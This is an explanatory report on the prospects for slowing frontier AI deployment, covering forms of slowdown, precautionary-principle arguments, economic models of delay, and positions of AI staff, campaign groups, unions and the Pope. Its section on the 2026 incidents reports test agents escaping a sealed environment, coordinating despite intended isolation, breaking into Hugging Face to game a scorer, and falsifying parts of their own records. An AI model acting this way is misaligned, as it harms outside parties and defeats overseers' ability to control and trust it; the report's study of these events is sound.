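# Can a Slower, Precautionary Approach to Frontier AI Deployment Win Support from Businesses and Legislators? Current Positions and Historical Cases

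## What slowing frontier AI deployment can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for frontier AI development to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the US president, Donald Trump, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Whether other businesses and legislators will support a slower approach depends a good deal on what "slower" means, which can range from a few weeks of extra testing to a permanent ban.

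Developing a frontier model starts with training, which has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Training takes a great deal of computing power, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses computing power to define whom it regulates. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies to whoever has "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model.

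The distinction between pretraining and post-training matters to anyone who wants to slow training down. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity captures only pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training, which a limit on perplexity would not have restricted.

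### Internal and external deployment

Deployment means putting a trained model to use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment makes it available to customers or the public. The same model can pose quite different risks in each setting, because customers get a version with refusal training, content filters and metered access, while employees often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Employees may also let the model run code on company servers or launch training runs.

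Developers normally use a frontier model internally before releasing it, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) argues for governing internal use on this basis. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because a model that the public never sees can still write code and analyse experiments for its successor.

An 11-week study of Anthropic's research work by METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, provides some evidence of how large this effect is. METR concluded that the company had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. The Indian Express reports that the models responsible were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable model estimated that they were about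 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, though that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Human researchers still direct the work. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Slowing release and slowing development are separate choices. An opinion piece in Observer argues for slowing release, on the model of the drug industry, where laboratories experiment freely but face restrictions before a product reaches the public. The analogy is weak in one respect, because an unreleased AI model can help developers build the next one, while an untested drug doesn't help chemists design another.

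Existing law also focuses more on release than on internal use. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model (DLA Piper, 2025), although Kwon and Casper point out that it also calls for quarterly summaries of internal use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

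### The incidents of 2026

An incident during internal testing did most to revive the debate. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, copies that work through a long task on their own, and lowered their safeguards because the test environment was sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

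Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They took no payment from the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack.

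The agents were trying to cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks and wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to how it worked. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in regardless. The attack did not help them, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to beat. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people; their target was nearly always the scorer.

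The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, and its agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's plans for repair. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators said where they thought it had redacted something important.

The breach did limited harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. At the time, the company was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected. OpenAI's later technical report added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Amodei (2026),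 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worried about the same conduct from more capable agents.

Not everyone reads the episode as a case of AI out of control. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters that switching off safeguards "is a human decision" (WTOP News, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). He is right about that, but nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. If the fault lay mainly in how OpenAI ran its tests, better laboratory practice might fix it without a general slowdown.

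According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation during tests, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. One company's bad practice therefore does not explain all the incidents. METR had already warned of the risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would withstand serious efforts to shut them down. It expected such operations to become harder to shut down within months.

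### From staged release to a ban

Proposals for slowing AI take seven main forms, which run roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

| Form | What it delays | Who decides | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Access for most customers, while a chosen few go first | The developer | The developer's judgement that early use went well |
| Required testing | Release, until the tests are complete | Lawmakers or a regulator set the tests; the developer still decides on release | Completion of the tests |
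| Waiting period | Release, for a fixed time | Lawmakers or a regulator, in advance | The calendar |
| Approval before release | Sale, or any use at all | A public authority, case by case | The authority's consent, which may never come |
| Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | The next step for any model that crosses a set line | The developer under its own policy, or a regulator under law | Safeguards that match the capability |
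| Temporary pause | A defined activity, such as large training runs | Companies by agreement, or a government | A date, or a condition fixed beforehand |
| Permanent ban | The activity, indefinitely | Lawmakers, or governments by treaty | Repeal |

Several of these already exist in some form. China requires security assessments for certain generative AI services, according to Observer. Companies' own safety policies already use thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Help with building a biological weapon is a typical example. Individual companies have also paused their own work. OpenAI stopped internal use of one long-running model after it misbehaved, and rebuilt its safety system. It also delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face incident.

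To see how much the forms of slowing deployment differ, suppose a company finishes training a model at the end of January, gives it to its own researchers in February and begins selling it at the start of June.

Staged release doesn't change the January or February dates. A few chosen customers get the model in June, and everyone else gets it in, say, August. Required testing may not delay anything, because the company can do it in the four months between February and June. That makes it fairly easy to accept, especially since the major developers already test their models before release, as thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If the tests must come before internal use, the February date slips as well.

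The effect of a waiting period depends as much on when it starts as on how long it lasts. If a company finishes training a model at the end of January and plans to sell it from June, a three-month wait from the end of training would end in April and leave the sale date unchanged. A six-month wait would delay the sale until August. A three-month wait starting when the company announces that the model is ready for sale would delay it until September if the announcement came in June.

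Requiring approval before release replaces the June date with one the company cannot know in advance. The February date may also move, depending on whether the rule is written to forbid selling an unapproved model or using one.

A threshold affects only models that cross it, but those models can miss any of the three dates, including the first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, that a model at the "Critical" level of its safety policy would need extra safeguards during development, even if the company never released it. The order of strictness is therefore only rough, because a threshold can take effect earlier than an approval rule.

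The effect of a pause depends on which activity stops and when. A six-month halt to new releases from the start of May moves the sale from June to November. A halt to large training runs over the same months delays the model's successor but changes none of the three dates, because this model is already finished. A permanent ban on sale cancels the June sale but lets the researchers keep their model. Only a ban on building such systems removes all three dates.

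Suppose the researchers start using the model in February to build that successor, and expect to finish in September. If an authority holds back the first model's release until December, the delay does not directly change the September date, although the lost revenue might. The company would then have its second model before the public had seen the first. A rule that covers only release can therefore widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about. Such a rule would also not have applied to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, which had no release date.

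Pacing, the term that Amodei and others have used since September 2026, means slowing how fast capabilities grow or reach the public so that safety work can keep up. It could draw on testing, thresholds or agreed limits, so it does not fit any single row of the table. Amodei says it does not mean halting training.

### Four things called support

Companies and politicians can support a slowdown with very different levels of commitment. A public statement commits them to the least. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly voiced agreement with Amodei, Observer reports, but doing so did not bind either of them to act. Someone may also support one form of slowdown and oppose another. Amodei wants pacing but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by thezvi.

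Voluntary conduct, such as OpenAI's decision to delay training runs, is better evidence because the company has to give something up. Promises of future conduct fall in between. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, but thezvi complains that the companies have given less than the full access they promised. Six AI companies also promised internal controls and outside audits in an accord they signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

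Backing a particular bill commits the backer to a specific text, which opponents can read and lawmakers may pass. Whether that shows support for a slowdown depends on what the bill would do. The three bills that Amodei endorsed in response to worries about China are meant to hold back China, so endorsing them does not amount to support for slowing American companies.

California's Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the bill became law on 29 September. The senators voted for disclosure requirements, and a developer that files its reports on time can still release its model on the day it planned. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future regulation "without freezing a technology".

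## When precaution justifies delay

A company that holds back a finished model gives up revenue now to guard against a harm that may never come. People who ask companies to do this usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in several versions. Supporters of these versions agree that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm, but they disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should have to supply it.

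### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't oblige them to adopt any particular measure, and they can still decide that a measure costs too much.

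The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came out of a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin, goes further. It drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and adds that whoever proposes an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". The weak version could let a regulator require extra testing of a frontier model before anyone had shown it to be dangerous, while the strong version would require the developer to show that the model was safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that much then depends on what exactly the developer must show. The strictest version listed in his *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) bans an activity until its backers prove that it poses "no appreciable risk".

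In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the analyst multiplies the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. Unproven harms and the benefits of going ahead both count in proportion to how likely they are. The weak version is compatible with this, since it mainly stops people from treating an unproven harm as if its probability were zero. The strong version is not, because it puts the burden of proof only on the developer. The benefits that people lose by waiting don't count until the developer has shown that the product is safe.

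Many people are more cautious than cost-benefit analysis recommends. In Sunstein's example, people choose between losing $20 for certain and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80, but most people would rather lose the $20. A legislator who shares that attitude will accept a somewhat larger expected loss to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, but only up to a limit.

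Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. California's SB 53 falls under disclosure because it requires transparency reports.

### The objection that every option is risky

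Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because delay and regulation create risks too. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency at the time said that strict limits on arsenic in drinking water had forced some American water companies to close, and that their customers then dug wells containing even more arsenic. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients but deprives others of treatment. If the people who want to release an AI model must prove that release will do no harm, one can equally ask the people who want to delay it to prove that delay will do no harm, and neither side could do so.

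*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends putting the burden of proof on firms as a way to make them research the risks of what they sell. That is a good reason to put the burden on AI developers, who know most about their own models, but the approach works only if they can meet the standard of proof. No agreed test would show that a frontier model is safe, so a law requiring full proof of safety could amount to a ban.

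In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed another solution, which was to restrict the principle to a "core" of cases where decision-makers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In these cases, they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The feared outcome must also be realistic. This answers Sunstein's objection because decision-makers must compare the worst outcomes of all the options, including delay.

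Sunstein himself had proposed something similar in 2005. His "anti-catastrophe principle" applies when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is. Even in those cases, he wants regulators to consider what precautions cost and what new risks they create.

People disagree about whether advanced AI meets Gardiner's conditions, and the condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Someone who expects only slightly better office software can easily forgo it for a while, but people who expect AI to cure cancer cannot easily forgo that, and they will also regard the worst outcome of delay as terrible.

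### The argument for delay, with numbers

The argument for delay rests on four premises: the harm could be irreversible, waiting would produce useful knowledge, people would act on that knowledge, and the losses from delay would be smaller than the harm it prevents. It doesn't require the strong version of the precautionary principle.

Suppose that delaying a technology loses 1 unit of benefit a year, and that releasing it now carries a 2 percent chance of an irreversible loss of 200 units, for an expected loss of 4 units. If a year of safety work halves the danger, it reduces the expected loss by 2 units, so the delay is worthwhile. If it removes only a tenth of the danger, the reduction is 0.4 units, which is less than the benefit lost by waiting. These numbers are illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows how much each premise matters.

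| Assumption | Expected loss avoided by a year's wait | Cost of the wait | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work halves the chance of loss | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The work removes only a tenth of the chance | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| The work halves the chance, but society could recover half of the loss | 1 | 1 | Break-even |
| The work could halve the chance, but people are only 40 percent likely to act on it | 0.8 | 1 | No |
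| The work halves the chance, but each year of delay costs 3 | 2 | 3 | No |

The same arithmetic shows when to end the delay. If a second year of work halves the remaining 1 percent chance, it saves 1 unit and loses 1. A third year would save only 0.5, so it makes sense to release the technology before then. A regulator who applied the strong version might refuse even after the third year, because the remaining 0.25 percent chance could still count as an appreciable risk.

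### Irreversible harm and gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model whether slowing a promising technology ever makes sense. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

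In their numerical example, society initially believes there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers this estimate slightly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, it would fall to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

A planner who wants the best result for society should switch a sector to the new technology once

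extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if stuck.

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The lasting loss includes the damage done by the new technology and the output that the old one would have produced. As μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, the condition holds for more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is therefore gradual, usually slow at first and faster later.

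The model's most surprising result is that full adoption takes longer when the new technology improves faster. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. This is because a technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its long-run benefits are very large, a few years' delay takes away only a small share of them.

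Those figures are not a forecast for AI. In the example, the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting gives up almost nothing at first. At the slower of the two growth rates, no sector meets the condition above for about the first 18 years. If the new technology started out 30 percent more productive than the old one, the least dangerous sectors would begin switching immediately.

The result also depends on damages being large. If damages are smaller than the new technology's output, gradual adoption is still best, but faster improvement in the technology then calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption may also be the better choice if regulation can prevent misuse. They caution that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain.

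Without regulation, businesses would switch to the technology earlier than the planner would, because each firm bears only part of the damage that its technology does to society. One remedy in the model is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others. With the right choice of sectors and date, this improves on having no regulation. A legislator could support this delay without supporting a general slowdown.

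The argument that irreversible harm justifies delay can be challenged in two ways. First, some harms from AI are reversible, since a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In those cases it may be better to let companies deploy their models and make them pay for any damage. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. Liability is much less help against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Second, delay also does irreversible harm if people die waiting for something that would have saved them.

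### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society learns about a technology as time passes, however few sectors use it. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. One objection is that people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Gans (2024) argues that if AI's harms come to light only through real-world use, faster adoption reveals them sooner, and that the case for speed is even stronger when adoption is reversible.

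In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They published that judgement in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach is evidence both for and against their view. Investigators learned things about how agents behave in large groups that they could hardly have learned from the models of 2023, but the breach harmed an outside company.

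Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in, but the company may always go slower. In their model, the company gains more than the public if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, so it is more eager than the public to press ahead. If such a company holds back anyway, the public is better off too. A speed limit therefore gives the best guaranteed result even when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. They leave open where to set the limit and who should set it.

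Learning about a danger also doesn't by itself reduce it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of AI safety research reduces risk, and calculates how much it would need to. The scenario uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimated a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if development ran at full speed for 18 months. Gan then sets two limits: the monthly risk must stay near 1 percent, and development may be delayed by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up.

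Without new safety work, the last model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would need to halve the risk almost six times. At the rate Gan assumes, this would take 17.2 months, or 2.9 months per halving, if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months, but it also has to develop the model in that time. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both limits. The 75 percent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but with other figures too, less productive safety research means a longer delay to reach the same level of safety.

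### Acting on what people learn

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a test can improve a decision about release only if those in charge are willing to change their plans when the model fails. Bostrom also worries about pausing too early. If nothing dramatic happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good.

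Conversely, a pause that politicians present as brief might become a permanent ban, keeping the technology off the market even after researchers have made it safe. In both cases, the delay has the same drawbacks as before, but the knowledge it produced has no effect.

A regulator who announces a strict policy may also lose the will to enforce it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this problem in their model, because the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. But the model leaves out the lobbying and elections that real regulators face.

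### Counting the cost of waiting

Bostrom's main argument is that delay could let people die who might otherwise be saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

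In the simplest version of the calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have about 1,400 with superintelligence. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to about 33 percent.

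These thresholds apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, but a legislator is more likely to be choosing between now and later. With 40 years left on average, each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the coming year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, waiting a year lowers each person's chance of reaching a good future by about 2 percentage points (2.5 percent times the 80 percent chance that a launch would have succeeded). Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if safety work cuts the risk by more than 2 points in that year, from 20 percent to below 18.

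In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress leaves little to wait for. But if the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in these models is never to launch.

These models include only people who are alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, while a few years' delay would harm those generations very little. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this wider view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. According to a note at the top of the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was originally going to cover the wider view as well, and it leaves out other important factors.

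Delay also hurts customers. In one of Gan's policies, the company spends the first year on safety research and then catches up on development, which is easier by then because its computing power has grown. If safety research is just productive enough for the policy to keep both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but 100 percent over the first two. A business that reports results quarterly would notice the two-year loss more. Gan does not put a price on the lower risk, so the model doesn't show whether it is worth the loss to customers.

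Gan and Bostrom also differ over when to wait. Bostrom would move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. Bostrom acknowledges that a pause could backfire, for example if work moved to less careful countries, or if computing power kept growing and allowed a sudden leap once the pause ended. But during Bostrom's pause the company would already be running the system for tests, as OpenAI was running its unreleased model when the agents escaped. Gan's limit on monthly risk applies throughout development, so a pause that starts after a company has exceeded it comes too late.

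## What researchers, employees and civil-society groups ask for

Bostrom and Gan disagree about when to slow AI down, but both assume it can be done. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter warning that nobody yet has the tools to do it. Their request is the most modest of several that researchers, employees and campaign groups have made since 2023. The most demanding groups want governments to ban the development of AI that surpasses humans.

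### Tools for slowing down later

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down now. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might then need more time, they said, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

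The signatories did not specify the tools. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, would first make companies more open about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, and then build ways for countries to verify that others are keeping an agreement.

Stan reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Almost a quarter signed anonymously. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

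By one count that thezvi quotes, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's signed the letter, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign do not necessarily disagree with it, since many may never have seen it, and well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate.

The signatories want quite different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, writes that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The number of signatures therefore measures support for having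 the option to slow down, and is weak evidence of how many signatories would use it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An earlier letter was much more confrontational. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, had asked the companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to keep staff from speaking publicly about risks.

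### Binding rules in place of promises

Campaign groups outside the companies ask for more. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026. The organisations include Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

The coalition wants the government, rather than companies, to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI. It wants independent evaluators to examine models before companies deploy them internally or externally, and it wants Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws. It cites the summer's incidents, several whistleblowers' accounts, and the weakness of voluntary transparency, under which each company decides how much to disclose.

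None of this is a request for a slowdown, and mandatory tests might not cause one. But the coalition also wants tests before internal deployment, so its proposed rules would have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### What unions and religious leaders want

Trade unions mostly ask for limits on how employers use AI, and say less about how fast developers build it. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions with nearly 15 million workers, wants to restrict surveillance at work, prevent algorithmic discrimination and give workers a say. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the more than 1,200 workers in the federation's survey said a human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay. In April 2026, the federation and 39 other groups asked Congress to make labour protections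 central to any AI law, according to Elletson's *Unions Ask Congress To Enact Worker-Friendly AI Legislation* (2026). These protections would bind businesses that buy AI but would hardly delay frontier models.

A moratorium on building data centres could delay frontier AI deployment by limiting computing power, but unions disagree about whether to support one. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants back a moratorium, while those of electricians and the building trades do not. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) notes that the building trades are already benefiting from the data-centre boom. In June 2026, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said she would not support a moratorium, telling Semafor that the country could have responsible construction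 and good union jobs (*AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*).

Press reports sometimes make the unions sound more supportive of a pause than they are. Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* says Shuler and the leaders of the car workers' and teachers' unions renewed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on AI development. But in the remarks it quotes, the three ask for protections, a fair share of the profits and human control, and none mentions a pause.

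The teachers' leader, Randi Weingarten, speaks most directly about catastrophe. She calls for safety to come first and says that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. She has criticised the industry even though her union has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

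Pope Leo XIV has gone further than the AFL-CIO on the pace of AI. In his first encyclical, a formal teaching document released on 25 May 2026, he called for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* lists his reasons, which include misinformation, war, workers' rights and the safety of children. He wants strong laws and independent oversight, but sets no date, threshold or method. The Catholic Church has 1.4 billion members, but they cannot all be counted as supporters of a slowdown.

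### The six-month pause of 2023

The best-known request for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Published on 22 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium.

The signatories feared propaganda, mass unemployment and loss of control, and blamed a race in which developers built systems they could not understand or predict. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was a short time to learn how to meet that standard, which resembles the strong version of the precautionary principle.

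More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported on it a week later. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and now has 31,810, so most people signed within six weeks.

No pause followed, and the leading companies went on to train much more powerful models. Later in 2023, many researchers signed a less specific text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no specific measures, so people who opposed a pause could sign it too.

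*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from other researchers, would have developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question was easy to agree with because it assumed that the danger was already known, and the answers do not show how many of the experts would have backed the unconditional pause that the letter demanded.

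Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers worried about AI for other reasons. The letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, but they rejected the letter. They argued that it dwelt on imagined future systems and neglected the harms companies were already causing, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power. They wanted rules to make companies open about their systems and accountable for them. They had a point about the remedy, because a halt to new training would not have affected models already in use.

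### A ban until superintelligence is safe

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement calls for a stricter but narrower measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition has no end date, but companies could go on training and selling less capable systems.

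The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures, and the total has since reached 134,015, more than four times that of the 2023 letter. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Daron Acemoglu also signed, although his own model supports gradual adoption rather than a ban.

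The organisers mention lost jobs, lost liberties, threats to national security and possible extinction. They also argue that controllable tools for medicine, energy and education can give people most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. This answers Bostrom's argument about the deaths that delay would cause only if narrower tools could cure most of the same diseases, and nobody knows whether they could.

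Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. It could still work as a ban, depending on who decides whether the two conditions are met, which the statement does not specify. Scientists might disagree for decades, and most of the public might never consent.

In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to come from the finding that only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation, so it would include anyone who wanted ordinary regulation and anyone with no opinion.

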